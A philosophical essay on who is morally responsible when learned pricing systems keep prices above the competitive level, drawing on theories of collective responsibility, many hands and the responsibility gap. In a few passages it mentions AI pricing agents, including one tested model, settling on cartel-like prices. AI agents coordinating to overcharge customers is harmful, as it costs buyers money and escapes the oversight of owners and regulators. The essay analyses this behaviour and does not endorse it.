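Lawson (2013) extends the principle to people who take part knowingly, whether or not they share the aim. This covers the owner who learns in July that the two systems are holding the price up and leaves them running through August. It is less clear that the principle covers the owner of a third shop with no software, who notices that everyone charges 1.81 and raises the price by hand. That owner knows about the harm and profits from it, but may not be taking part in what the other two shops are doing.

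Petersson objects to any theory that drops causes altogether, fearing that blame will become arbitrary if a person can be to blame for a harm without any causal involvement in it. Petersson would rather admit that some questions of responsibility have no definite answer. Someone deciding whether a whole population shares the blame for a dictator's rule should first ask whose acts or omissions affected it, and only then what those people thought they were doing as a group.

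When people cause harm without acting as a group, it is harder to assign responsibility without looking at causes. Fishing fleets can empty a stretch of sea although no crew sees itself as part of a common project. If blame for a shared harm required an intention to take part, and blame for one's own conduct required having made a difference alone, every crew would escape, and so would the owners of forty shops who each wanted only their own profit. An investigator has no plans or memberships to go by, and so has to start from the harm and trace who was causally involved. Causal involvement does not by itself make anyone blameworthy, and working out how much each party contributed is a separate problem.

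### Sharing a duty without sharing blame

Iris Marion Young thought that blame was often the wrong thing to look for. Her main example was the sweatshop. When people ask who is liable for the conditions there, everyone has an excuse: they did not know, they were working for somebody else, or competition left them no choice. An owner who uses pricing software can offer the same three excuses, pointing to the software's developer instead of an employer.

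Young's social connection model supplements liability. Under it, everyone whose actions help sustain an unjust structure shares a responsibility to change it, including consumers and even the exploited workers. Buddeberg (2026) stresses in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* that this responsibility is forward-looking. Its purpose is to get people to change the structure together, not to single out wrongdoers for punishment. What each person should do depends on their position, their power to act and what they know.

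Buddeberg applies this to the production and use of AI. People in East Africa and South-East Asia who label training data often work very long hours on short contracts, for pay at or below subsistence level, and few users of the finished systems know this. Buddeberg argues that users and citizens have a duty to help expose such conditions and press for better rules, even when success looks unlikely. She combines Young's view with that of Karl-Otto Apel, who held that people who can argue with one another share responsibility for discovering common problems and making sure somebody addresses them. Apel's view is a useful addition for harms like the overcharge, because nobody can be assigned to fix them until somebody has noticed them.

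In the case of the shops, the model avoids most of the problems about intentions and group minds. Both owners help to keep the price up and both profit from it, so both should help to bring it down, even if neither could have known earlier. The developers share this task, and may have to do more of it because they know more about how the systems learn. Customers would have some share too, but it depends on what they know and can do, and a buyer who has never heard of the 1.47 can do very little.

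But Young was writing about structural injustice, and probably not every high price is one. Paying 0.34 too much for a phone case is a loss, and perhaps an unfair one. It would look more like a structural injustice if the product were heating fuel, most sellers used similar software, and poorer households went cold. Even then, a court could not use Young's model to work out how much anyone should pay back.

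### When rival owners ought to organise

Held's passengers need one another to stop the bully, but either shop owner could remove most of the overcharge alone. Suppose one owner caps the price at 1.47 while the other shop stays at 1.81. On the game's demand curve, the other shop loses more than half its sales, and the overcharge falls from 34,000 a month to about 7,800. The first shop earns about 4 per cent more than before. The other shop could then raise its own profit by almost half by also coming down to 1.47, which would eliminate the overcharge without any communication between the owners. Both would then make about a third less profit than at 1.81, the same as under ordinary competition.

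So a duty to organise adds little for an owner who learns the truth in July, because the obvious remedy is to cap the price, which does not require the rival's help. A larger market may be different, for instance if the shop that cuts its price is too small to serve the customers who want to switch to it.

Some things do require both shops. In variant (a), the owners may need to cooperate just to run the forced-deviation test on both systems together. Neither owner could have a duty to arrange this without some reason to suspect that 1.81 is well above the competitive price and that the rival's system helps to keep it there. If Björnsson is right that nobody has to make an appeal that is bound to fail, there would also need to be some prospect that the other owner would respond.

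Competition law makes the appeal awkward. Rivals who discuss what they will charge may be suspected of making an agreement, and wanting lower prices may not protect them. In 1982, the US Supreme Court ruled against doctors in Maricopa County, Arizona, who had agreed on *maximum* fees. Two shops that promised each other never to charge more than 1.47 would run a similar risk in the US.

This puts the owners in a similar position to Petersson's first pair, who were blameless because they could not communicate. The owners can communicate, though, and the law gives them a reason to avoid only certain conversations. Either owner can go to the competition authority alone, and the authority could ask for both systems and test them without passing one shop's data to the other. Shops that belong to a trade association have even less excuse. Larry May uses the term "putative group" for people who have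 not organised but already have the leadership and solidarity to do so, and he thinks they share responsibility if they fail to organise to prevent a harm. An association could ask for independent testing of its members' software without any member telling another what it plans to charge.

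## Many hands: each contributor's part

The owner of one of forty shops can truthfully say that prices would have been much the same without that shop. Public officials often have a similar excuse. *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) calls this the problem of many hands: when many officials contribute to a policy in different ways, it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility for it to any of them.

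According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a book by the philosophers Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart defines the problem more narrowly, limiting it to cases in which one can reasonably hold a group responsible for an outcome but none of the individuals in it. The two shops in variant (a) may not fit that definition, because it is doubtful that their owners are responsible as a pair. But customers may worry more that nobody will answer for the overcharge. Philosophers use the term "responsibility void" for cases in which several people produce an outcome and none of them is individually responsible for it.

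Thompson thought that blaming whoever was in charge, or the organisation as a whole, was a distortion, and preferred to ask what each official had caused and how willingly. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) adds that who is responsible depends a good deal on how one describes the harm. Perhaps no individual caused the environmental damage from an oil spill, but somebody may well have caused the failure to take the usual precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, no single owner caused high prices across a town, but a particular owner did leave a program running without a price cap.

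Thompson concedes that the damage can exceed the sum of the individual faults. For such cases, Thompson proposes appointing named people to oversee how an organisation works, so that everyone knows whom to blame next time. In variant (b), the developer could appoint someone to monitor how its copies affect prices. In variant (a), the shops belong to no organisation that could appoint anyone.

### Being a cause without making the difference

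Three people walking in the woods find a jogger trapped under a fallen tree trunk. Any two of them could lift it, but all three do. If a cause must be something without which the outcome would not have happened, none of the three was a cause of the jogger's rescue, because the other two would have lifted the trunk anyway.

In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) use this example to introduce a better test from legal theory. Under this two-step test, an act is a cause if it is a *necessary element of a sufficient set* (NESS).

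1. Find a set of acts that people actually performed and that together guaranteed the outcome, whatever anyone else did.
2. Take one act out of the set. If the remaining acts no longer guarantee the outcome, the act was a cause.

An act contributes to an outcome if it is a necessary element of at least one set of acts that is enough to produce that outcome. Suppose three walkers lift a tree trunk to free a jogger, when any two of them could have lifted it but one could not. Each walker is a necessary element of two different pairs, so all three helped to free the jogger.

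With a third shop in the pricing case, each owner either lets the system charge 1.81 or caps the price at 1.37, about the competitive price with three sellers. The demand curve is unchanged, and the overcharge depends on how many shops charge the high price.

| Shops charging 1.81 | Overcharge a month |
|---|---|
| Three | about 47,000 |
| Two | about 13,100 |
| One | about 4,100 |

Suppose the harm is an overcharge of at least 10,000 a month, and all three shops charge 1.81. No owner could have prevented the harm alone, because the other two shops would still have overcharged their customers by 13,100. Any two of the high prices are enough to produce the harm, but one is not. Each owner's choice was therefore a cause, just as each walker's effort was.

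The owners, not their systems, make the choices in this calculation. Braham and van Hees assume that every player can reflect on their own beliefs and desires and control what they do. They also count omissions as choices, so an owner who learns in July what the system is doing and lets it keep running has made a choice.

### Counting the ways out

A person can help cause a harm without being responsible for it. If a driver hands over the car to an armed robber, who then uses it in a bank robbery, the driver has helped to cause the robbery, but nobody would hold the driver responsible. Braham and van Hees therefore ask what else the person could have done. For each option, they count the feasible combinations of other people's actions in which the option would not be a cause of the outcome. They call this number the option's avoidance potential. Someone who was a cause of the outcome is responsible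 for it if an acceptable alternative had a higher avoidance potential than the option they chose.

The other two shops can behave in four ways. The table shows what follows for the third owner.

| The other two shops | If this owner charges 1.81 | If this owner caps the price |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.81 | Harm, and this owner is a cause | Harm, but this owner is not a cause |
| Only the first charges 1.81 | Harm, and this owner is a cause | No harm |
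| Only the second charges 1.81 | Harm, and this owner is a cause | No harm |
| Both cap their prices | No harm | No harm |
| Ways of not being a cause | 1 | 4 |

Since 4 is more than 1, this owner is responsible if the cap was an acceptable option. The same holds for the other two, so all three are responsible for a harm that none of them could have prevented.

The top row matters most, because capping the price there removes this owner from the causes of the harm, even though it does not stop the harm. Braham and van Hees defend this with the case of two snipers who shoot a victim at the same moment. The second would have shot anyway, so the first could not have saved the victim. The first is still responsible, because he could have avoided being a cause of the death by not shooting.

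Whether the cap is acceptable is a moral question, and Braham and van Hees deliberately leave the standard open. If all three owners capped their prices, each would earn about half what they earn at 1.81. That is a large drop, but it leaves them with the profit they would make under ordinary competition. A cap that put the shop out of business might be too much to ask. Braham and van Hees would not ask a farmer to keep every cow off a common pasture if the family would then starve, but they might ask for a smaller herd.

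They also count only what the others might *feasibly* do. Suppose Joan would like to go to a wedding with two friends. One prefers a Bob Dylan concert, and the other will go to the wedding only if all three do, so Joan goes to the cinema with the second friend. Joan can blame herself for missing the wedding, but she isn't responsible for the three of them not being there together, because her friends' preferences ruled that out.

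An owner might object that the figure of 10,000 is arbitrary, which it is. The verdict does not depend on it, though.

| Harm in question | Ways of not being a cause at 1.81 | Ways of not being a cause with a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Any overcharge at all | 0 | 4 |
| At least 10,000 a month | 1 | 4 |
| The full 47,000 a month | 3 | 4 |

Every shop was necessary for the full 47,000, and any one owner could have reduced the sum to 13,100 by capping the price. The excuse that one shop makes no difference is true only under some descriptions of the harm, and even then it does not remove responsibility.

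The counts do not measure each owner's share of the responsibility. Braham and van Hees say only that each owner bears some, though they note that avoidance potential would be a natural basis for measuring how much. Their companion paper, *Degrees of Causation*, develops a measure of how much each contributor caused, which is different from how responsible each one is.

### The overgrazed common

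Braham and van Hees apply the method to the tragedy of the commons, in which herders share a pasture. Whatever the others do, each herder does best by not restricting their own herd, so nobody restricts theirs and the grass runs out. Braham and van Hees prove that somebody is responsible for this outcome.

1. All the herders together graze enough to ruin the pasture. Remove herders from the group until removing one more would save it.
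2. Everyone left in this smallest group is a cause of the ruin, by the NESS test.
3. Each of them had an acceptable alternative, such as a smaller herd, that would not have been a cause.
4. The only feasible behaviour by the others is unrestricted grazing. Against that, the smaller herd offers one way of not being a cause, and the full herd offers none.
5. So everyone in the group is responsible, and the group has at least one member.

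If every herder belongs to some such group, then every herder is responsible. Braham and van Hees note that people usually assume, without saying so, that every herder does belong to one. The assumption would be false for a herder with one thin goat if no group needed that goat's grazing to ruin the pasture.

The comparison with pricing is imperfect because a herder who cares only about profit overgrazes, while a shop owner who cares only about this month's profit would cap the price. With both rivals at 1.81, the cap earns the owner about 11 per cent more, and it is also the better choice if one or both rivals have already capped their prices.

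This causes trouble for the method because Braham and van Hees count behaviour by the others as feasible only if it is part of some equilibrium. An equilibrium is usually a combination of choices that nobody could improve on by changing their own choice alone. If each month is treated as a separate game, the only equilibrium is for all three owners to cap their prices. The bottom row of the first table of cases is then the only feasible one, and both options score 1. Since neither option scores higher, nobody is responsible under the method, even though all three owners can see 1.81 on one another's shelves.

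That verdict is absurd, and there are two ways to avoid it. One is to treat the months as a single long game, in which high prices can be an equilibrium if a cut now would lead rivals to cut later. The other is to replace the counting with probabilities. Braham and van Hees do this in *Voids or Fragmentation*, where they describe avoidance as choosing whatever makes one less likely to be a cause. If an owner thinks that each rival, independently, is 90 per cent likely to charge 1.81, then charging 1.81 has a 99 per cent chance of being a cause of the harm, and capping the price has no chance of being one. Probabilities seem the better choice for learned prices, since Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that most of their programs had not settled on the best replies to each other, as an equilibrium requires.

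### Who is in the game and what they know

The method assesses only the people the modeller includes in the game. Braham and van Hees illustrate the problem with a neighbour who promises to water a plant and forgets. The NESS test counts the neighbour's failure to water the plant as a cause of its death, but it would also count the Queen of England's. The choice of players therefore already reflects a view about whose conduct matters.

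The three-shop calculation left out the developers. Suppose, as in variant (b), that one developer supplied all three shops and could have tested the system and trained it to keep prices near the competitive level. The three owners can cap or not cap their prices in eight combinations. If the developer releases the system unchanged, the harm follows in four of these, so it avoids being a cause only in the other four, whereas if it retrains the system first, it avoids being a cause in all eight. The developer is responsible on the same terms as the owners, but unlike any of them, it could have prevented the harm alone.

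All these counts also rest on the assumption that the players know the game. Braham and van Hees assume that everyone knows what each person can do and what would result from every combination of actions, and is uncertain only about what the others will choose. They present this as a first step, and defend it on the grounds that uncertainty about other people makes cases with many hands difficult.

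Real owners know much less, and an owner who has never heard of the 1.37 cannot compare the table's two columns. The calculation shows that being only one among many is no excuse, which leaves ignorance as the main one. How good an excuse ignorance is depends on what the owner or developer could have found out about the system.

### Rules that depend on what rivals do

A more technical limit matters a great deal for learned pricing. Braham and van Hees describe two assassins who want the same person dead. The first can poison the victim in the morning. The second can shoot the victim in the afternoon, after seeing whether the poison is working, and decides to shoot only if there has been no poisoning. The first assassin uses the poison, the second doesn't shoot, and the victim dies.

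The NESS test counts the second assassin's plan as a cause of the death, even though he did nothing. The plan alone guarantees the death, because the victim dies of the poison if there is any and of a bullet if there isn't. The test goes wrong because it treats a conditional plan as an act.

A learned pricing rule can make a shop's price depend on what its rivals charge. Suppose the third shop's system sees its rivals' prices before setting its own, and has learned to charge 1.37 when both rivals charge 1.81, but 1.81 when only one of them does. Both rivals charge 1.81 all year, so the third shop charges 1.37 all year. The first shop's high price does not guarantee the harm by itself, but it does in combination with the third shop's rule, because the third shop would have gone up to 1.81 if the second had come down to 1.37. The test therefore counts the third shop as a cause of the overcharge,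 even though it is the only shop that never overcharged anyone.

Braham and van Hees propose applying the test to what people actually did, using a game's extensive form, which sets out the moves in order. They do not carry this out. Applied this way, the test gives the right answer in the example, because the shops posted prices of 1.81, 1.81 and 1.37, and the two high prices are enough without the third.

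Enforcement is harder to handle this way. The second assassin's unused plan made no difference to the first, so it seems right to leave it out. But if two enforcing systems both stay at 1.81 all year, the year's moves don't include how each would respond to a price cut, even though those responses may explain why the price held.

But the extensive form can include earlier moves, and a program that learned not to cut prices must have learned it from something. Perhaps the first shop's system tried a cut in March, the second shop's system answered with a price war, and the first has stayed at 1.81 ever since. The price war then actually happened, and it helped cause the overcharge in August even though prices were low while it lasted. If the program instead learned in simulation before the shop switched it on, as Q-learning programs mostly would have to, the price wars took place on the developer's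 computers, against a simulated rival. This part of the explanation then leads back to the developer, not to the shop across the road.

Following such a chain requires a test for indirect causes. In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers objects that Braham and van Hees connect each person's strategy to the outcome with no steps in between. Beckers instead uses causal models, whose equations show how each event depends on earlier ones, and counts an act as an indirect cause if every link in the chain from it to the outcome passes the NESS test.

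A chain of links alone would count too many things as causes. Suppose one assassin holds fire and another then shoots the victim. If the first had fired, the victim would have collapsed and the second bullet would have missed. A chain of links therefore runs from the first assassin's *not* shooting to the death. Beckers excludes such cases by also requiring an alternative act that would not have caused the outcome along the same route or part of it. The first assassin's alternative was to shoot, which would have killed the victim by part of that route, so holding fire was not a cause. The price war in March would presumably meet this requirement. If the second shop's system had not retaliated, the first would have kept cutting prices, and there would have been no overcharge in August.

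Beckers also changes what a person ought to avoid. Braham and van Hees consider the chance of being a cause of the harm, whereas Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, whose definitions Beckers discusses, consider the chance that the harm happens at all. Either approach can give the wrong answer. In one of Beckers's examples, two people each control a switch on a bomb. The second thinks it 60 per cent likely that the first will turn on their switch, and turns on the other, which makes the explosion certain. Because of the way the bomb is wired, this gives the second person only a 40 per cent chance of being a cause of the explosion, whereas leaving the switch off would have given them a 60 per cent chance.

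If responsibility depended only on the chance of the harm, nobody in a firing squad of ten would be responsible. Each member is sure that the other nine will shoot, so no single shot changes the victim's chances. Beckers therefore compares the chance of the harm first and, when that is equal, the chance of causing it. An owner who is certain that both rivals will stay at 1.81 is in the same position as a squad member. The harm of at least 10,000 will happen either way, but the owner is responsible for choosing to be one of its causes.

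### A decision that nobody supported

In the cases so far, somebody was responsible for each harm with many contributors, at least if the contributors knew what they were doing. Philip Pettit argued that even then, a harm can occur for which nobody is responsible. His example is a committee of three workers who must decide whether to give up some pay for a safety device. Under their rules, they install the device if each of three questions gets a yes from a majority.

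| | Is the danger serious? | Would the device work? | Is the loss of pay bearable? | Supports the device? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Worker B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but the rules require it |

All three workers oppose the device, but they get it anyway. Pettit imagines the spouses of the less well-off workers complaining that the pay cut is unfair. Each worker can reply that he or she opposed it and could not have foreseen what the procedure would do. Pettit thinks the spouses can blame only the group.

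Braham and van Hees reply to Pettit that each worker's votes were a cause of the decision by the NESS test, and that each worker could have avoided being a cause by voting no on all three questions. Their responsibility therefore depends on whether it was acceptable to vote against their real opinions. If it was, all three are responsible. If they had to vote sincerely, none of them had an acceptable alternative, and Pettit is right. Braham and van Hees think that insincere voting is harder to justify when a committee of experts is judging facts, and easier when people are voting on their interests or values. The workers' questions seem to involve both facts and interests or values.

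Duijf and Van De Putte (2021), in *The problem of no hands*, agree that such a committee has no void if its members may vote as they like, but they show that other committees can have one even when members vote freely. In their example, three experts advise a government on a farm policy by answering whether it would create inequality among farmers, whether it would produce a food surplus, and whether the country needs a surplus. Under the rules, the committee adopts the policy if there would be no inequality and the other two answers match, so that the country gets a surplus only if it needs one. All three experts answer that the policy would create no inequality and would produce a surplus, but that the country does not need one, so the committee rejects the policy.

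Suppose the rejection was a mistake. An expert could have made their own answers favour the policy by changing the one about the surplus to no. But if one colleague had said yes to both of the last two questions, and the other had said no to the surplus and yes to the need, that change would have turned an adoption into a rejection. Changing the answer about the need could do the same if the colleagues voted in other ways. No other set of answers does at least as well whatever the colleagues vote and better in some cases, so each expert did as much as anyone could to avoid the rejection. Duijf and Van De Putte conclude that none of the experts is responsible for it.

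The trouble arises because a yes about the surplus supports the policy if the country needs food and counts against it otherwise. Duijf and Van De Putte prove that voids of this kind cannot arise when a yes to a given question, if it affects the decision at all, always pushes it in the same direction.

Their proof is about committees, but it suggests what to look for in a market. In the three-shop case, an owner who caps the price never increases the overcharge, so an owner who wants to avoid overcharging knows to set a cap. The effect of a single price change is harder to predict when rivals use learned rules. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced one program to raise its price, the rival usually cut its own. An owner trying to bring prices down one change at a time might therefore not know whether to raise or cut the price. A lasting cap avoids most of this difficulty, because a shop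 that charges the competitive price is not overcharging its own customers, whatever its rivals do.

Even without a void, there may be nobody who is responsible for every feature of an outcome. In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees describe an economics department that must hire Ben, Alice or Charlie. Ben and Alice are social choice theorists and Charlie is an econometrician. The three committee members vote for different candidates, and the chair breaks the tie in favour of Ben. The member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the hiring of a social choice theorist, since a vote for Charlie would have made that less likely, but not for the hiring of a man. The member who voted for Charlie is partly responsible for the hiring of a man, but not for the hiring of a social choice theorist.

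Braham and van Hees prove that if no one person can force every outcome, a procedure that leaves no responsibility voids, so that somebody is always responsible for each feature of the result, must sometimes make different people responsible for different features. Customers who demand one culprit for the whole overcharge may therefore be asking for too much, except perhaps in variant (b), where a single developer supplies every shop.

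### Competition and cooperation

Duijf argues in separate work that whether a responsibility void is possible depends on how the people involved should have reasoned. In a competitive setting, each person should ask "What should I do?", while in a cooperative one, each should ask "What should we do?" and then play a part in the best plan for the group.

Duijf holds that competitive settings contain no responsibility voids. If people were right to reason individually, they did not form a group that could be responsible for the outcome, so no responsibility is left unassigned, even if the result is a tragedy. If they were wrong to reason individually, as members of a committee might be, those who did so are to blame.

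Cooperative settings can contain responsibility voids, because people who are all trying to do what is best for the group may still fail through reasonable mistakes. They may have good grounds for different beliefs about the facts, or they may guess wrongly about each other. Braham and van Hees illustrate the second kind of mistake with two friends who agree to meet but forget to say where. There are two equally likely places, and the friends pick different ones. Neither could have made a choice with a better chance of success, so neither is responsible for the failure.

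Learned coordination in variants (a) and (b) looks competitive, because each system works for its own shop's profit and the owners are supposed to be competing. By Duijf's argument there is then no void, by which Duijf means a case where a *group* is responsible and no member is. But if the owners could not have known what their systems were doing, no owner is responsible for the overcharge. Braham and van Hees would call that a void and Duijf would call it a tragedy, though the customers lose the same amount either way. The owners escape blame in that case because of what they did not know, not because there were several of them.

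Even if the owners had asked what "we" should do, that would not have helped, at least if "we" means the shops, because the best plan for the shops as a team is to charge the monopoly price. The agents in variant (c) come closest to reasoning this way, and the overcharge results from their success. The voids that Duijf finds in cooperative settings are failures to do what the group was trying to do, so they are not a model for a price floor that works.

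They do fit what might happen when the owners try to fix the problem. Suppose both owners in variant (a) begin to suspect the truth and each wants the two systems tested together, but for legal reasons they do not confer. There are two equally good testing laboratories, and each owner sends its system to a different one. Neither laboratory can run the test because it has only one of the systems. Like the friends who missed each other, neither owner chose badly. Duijf points out that an agreement or an obvious option can prevent this sort of void. The competition authority is such an option for the owners, and an owner who knows that and still sends its system elsewhere can no longer say that the failure was nobody's fault.

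## What developers and deployers could foresee and control

The owners' main remaining excuse is that they did not know what their systems were doing, and the developers may say the same. Philosophers have debated this kind of excuse since 2004, when Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* that nobody can justly be held responsible for some of the harm that learning machines cause. A responsibility gap exists when a machine causes harm and no human meets the conditions for blame.

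### Matthias's argument

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely among alternatives in the light of those facts.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator answers for normal use and the manufacturer answers for defects.
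3. The maker of a learning machine cannot predict what it will do in a given situation, because the machine changes its own rules as it works.
4. The operator often cannot supervise it either, because it has more information than the operator or works too fast.
5. So neither has enough control, and it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible.

A candle illustrates the second step. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. For the third step, Matthias imagines a learning lift system that makes an executive miss an important meeting by leaving them waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer may have proved that average waiting times will eventually become as short as possible, but could not have predicted this wait. A machine that learns by trial and error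 has to make some errors, so the long wait need not be a design fault. Matthias also thinks that society will not give up such machines and so has to deal with the gap.

The third step fits some pricing systems poorly. It is most convincing for a machine that keeps learning in use, because its developer never has a finished version to test. But Q-learning programs would have to do most of their learning in simulation, and a language model's training usually ends before a shop starts using it, so in both cases the developer has a fairly settled version to test.

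A more serious problem is that Matthias treats makers who cannot predict a particular error as lacking the control that responsibility requires. He considers the reply that makers can foresee errors statistically, for example by knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run within 1 per cent of their best performance. He rejects it because such a figure does not guarantee that a given machine will make no errors. But people can be to blame for taking a risk without knowing how it will turn out. Someone who fires a gun into a crowd is to blame even if they cannot predict whom the bullet will hit.

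Suppose that a quarter of the pairs of shops using a certain system end up at 1.81. GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions when Tran and Yu tested it, which gives the figure some support, though eight sessions are very few. A developer that supplies twenty such pairs should expect about five to overcharge, costing customers a total of 170,000 a month. If the pairs are independent, the chance that none overcharges is about 0.3 per cent, so the developer can be almost certain that some towns will pay too much, even though it cannot say which. Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without proper warnings, but treats this as a separate matter. With pricing systems, selling without proper warnings is a large part of the customers' complaint.

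### Several machines with different owners

Matthias says that as the maker of a learning machine loses influence over it, the environment gains influence. In variant (a), the environment includes a rival's learning system, which the developer cannot inspect. Even a developer with complete knowledge of one system might not be able to predict the price. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's Q-learning programs charged much less when they were paired with unfamiliar partners, although the programs had not changed.

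Divided ownership limits what owners can foresee much more than what they can control. Each owner sets only one of the two prices, but either could remove most of the overcharge by capping their own. A cap works whatever the system has learned, so the owner doesn't have to predict anything. Ignorance is therefore a better excuse than lack of control, though owners can often reduce their ignorance.

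Llorca Albareda (2025) argues in *Uncovering the gap* that the responsibility gap reduces either to the problem of many hands or to the question of whether a collective can be responsible, depending on what kind of agency AI systems have. The collective approach is unpromising for the two systems, which do not behave like a single agent and may not be fit for blame. The many-hands approach is more promising, since every owner can be responsible under Braham and van Hees's method even when none could have prevented the harm alone. But the method assumes that the owners know what their choices could lead to, so it leaves the part of Matthias's argument about knowledge unanswered.

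Isaac Taylor also doubts that groups can fill the gap, because he finds that the usual models of collective responsibility either do not fit the use of AI or supply a kind of responsibility that leaves most of the problem unsolved. Wood (2024) replies that, with military AI, some human will almost always be responsible for deciding to deploy a weapon and for the consequences. Each shop owner also decided to switch a system on. That decision makes the owner a cause of the overcharge, but the owner is to blame only if there was some reason to expect it.

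### Too many people to hold responsible

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that when AI causes harm, the problem is usually that many people are responsible. Kiener uses "responsibility" to mean answerability, a duty to explain and justify one's conduct to the people it harmed. On this view, people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm. They need not have been at fault.

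Kiener's main example, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child despite having taken every reasonable precaution. It would be callous of the driver to walk away and call it bad luck. The child's parents are entitled to an explanation and to an assurance that the driver took care. Kiener supports this with John Gardner's idea that a reason still applies after someone fails to do what it requires. A parent who cannot take the children to the beach today still has a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow. For the lorry driver, the next best thing includes answering to the family.

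With AI, many people are in the driver's position. In one of Kiener's cases, an engineer's software speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but sometimes mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. The car's owner has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. The software's mistake and the tyres together cause a crash. Neither person was at fault, but both are answerable. Adding more contributors would not release either of them, because responsibility is not a fixed amount that has to be divided among everyone involved. Kiener thinks the real difficulty is practical, since there may be too many people to hold them all answerable, and picking out a few would be arbitrary.

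The two shops have only two owners and at most two developers, so the number of people involved is not a difficulty, but it is less clear that they had the required obligation. A driver must guard against hitting people, but a shop has no such obvious duty to keep its prices low. The obligation would have to be narrower, perhaps to guard against software that removes the competition customers rely on. If shops have that obligation, an owner who learns the truth in July owes customers an explanation even for the six months in which nobody could have known.

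A critic may say that this still leaves a gap in blame. Kiener replies that it is unclear why anyone would need blame once a fair practice of answering is in place, but accepts that blame may be appropriate if the answers reveal a fault. Deciding whether someone was at fault again requires asking what they should have known. A developer that tested its system carefully and one that never tested it both have to answer, but customers would reasonably judge their answers differently.

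Other proposals ask people to take responsibility beyond what they could foresee and control. In an earlier paper, *Can we bridge AI’s responsibility gap at will?*, Kiener asked whether certain people could make themselves responsible simply by saying so. Trystan Goetze argues that makers should take responsibility for systems with which they are "morally entangled". Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, class this approach as vicarious responsibility, meaning responsibility for what another does. Ibo van de Poel and Martin Sand also argue for responsibility beyond control. A developer that promised to answer for its system in any market would give customers somebody to complain to. But the promise would not show that the developer had done anything wrong, and a developer that refused might be more at fault than one that agreed.

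### Gaps in control

In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) argue that responsibility gaps cannot exist. They define a gap as a case in which an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, but no human is to blame. If blame is fitting, they argue, there is a reason to blame someone. There can be no reason to do the impossible, so it must be possible to blame someone, which contradicts the definition.

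If a defender of responsibility gaps drops the claim that blame is fitting, and says only that a serious harm has occurred and nobody is to blame, that description also fits many ordinary accidents. Defenders often argue that blame is missing because a human who had done the same thing would be to blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call this the anthropomorphic mistake, because a machine that cannot respond to moral reasons is more like a young child than an adult. The comparison with humans also helps little in pricing, because it is far from obvious that human managers deserve blame if they keep prices high just by watching each other. It is therefore hard to say how much blame is missing when software does the same.

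Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also think that people overlook indirect blame. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash when it happens, but is to blame for getting into the car. With artificial agents, somebody else may have made the earlier mistake, such as an engineer who left out a safety measure. They therefore prefer to speak of control gaps. An agent has a control gap if it has less control over its actions than it morally ought to have or imitate, and so exposes others to an unacceptable risk. Those who design, build and regulate the agent have a duty to close the gap.

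They describe four ways to do this. One is to turn the system into a moral agent, which nobody yet knows how to do with pricing software. The others are easier to apply. An owner could understand the system well enough to step in when its prices look wrong, the developer could build in a price cap as a safety barrier, and regulators could restrict which systems shops may use.

This approach is useful because the duty exists before anyone overpays, and a developer can breach it even if its system never does harm. But it is hard to say how much risk is acceptable. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks mostly discuss accidents, where the harm is obvious. With prices, one first has to decide how far above 1.47 a price can go before charging it wrongs anybody.

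Oimann and Tollon write in *Responsibility gaps and technology* that the debate about gaps repeats older disputes in the theory of responsibility, particularly about the importance of attitudes such as resentment. That helps explain why Kiener finds an abundance of responsibility where Matthias finds none. Kiener counts a duty to answer as responsibility even where resentment would be out of place. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are concerned with blame, for which answering is not enough. They could still agree with Kiener about most of what the shops and developers should have done.

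### An impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga try to prove mathematically that accountability must fail once AI agents are autonomous enough. Their model is a network of people and AI agents, in which a link means that one party's output influences another. They assume that an AI agent acts partly on a policy that people would approve and partly on one of its own. They describe each agent with two numbers between 0 and 1. Executive autonomy measures how often the agent acts in ways its supervisor would not approve, and epistemic autonomy measures how much of what the agent believes cannot be inferred from what its supervisor believes. The product of the two is the agent's compound autonomy. They also assume that influence around any loop in the network settles to one stable result, and that people can foresee an outcome to some degree if and only if they affect it.

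The theorem concerns four conditions, or axioms, that a fair division of responsibility is supposed to meet.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Attributability | Only parties that affected an outcome bear responsibility for it |
| Foreseeability | No party's share exceeds the probability it could have given the outcome, based on its action and what it knew |
| Non-vacuity | At least one party has a share above some minimum |
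| Completeness | The shares add up to 1 |

The proof looks at a loop that contains at least one person and one AI agent, with *n* members in all.

1. Some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, so by attributability only they can be responsible.
2. No member can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − *A*, where *A* is the lowest compound autonomy of the AI agents involved.
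3. By foreseeability, no member's share can exceed 1 − *A*, so all the shares together come to at most *n*(1 − *A*).
4. Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible if *A* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*.

Tibebu and Shemtaga call this threshold the accountability horizon. In one of their examples, ten traders and compliance officers work with eight trading agents, and the smallest mixed loop has three members, which puts the threshold at about 0.67. The agents' lowest compound autonomy is 0.62, so a fair division is still possible. If that minimum rose to 0.70, each of the three members could bear at most 0.30, leaving a tenth of the responsibility unassigned. Their checks on 3,000 randomly generated networks show that the formulas behave as expected but provide no evidence about real systems.

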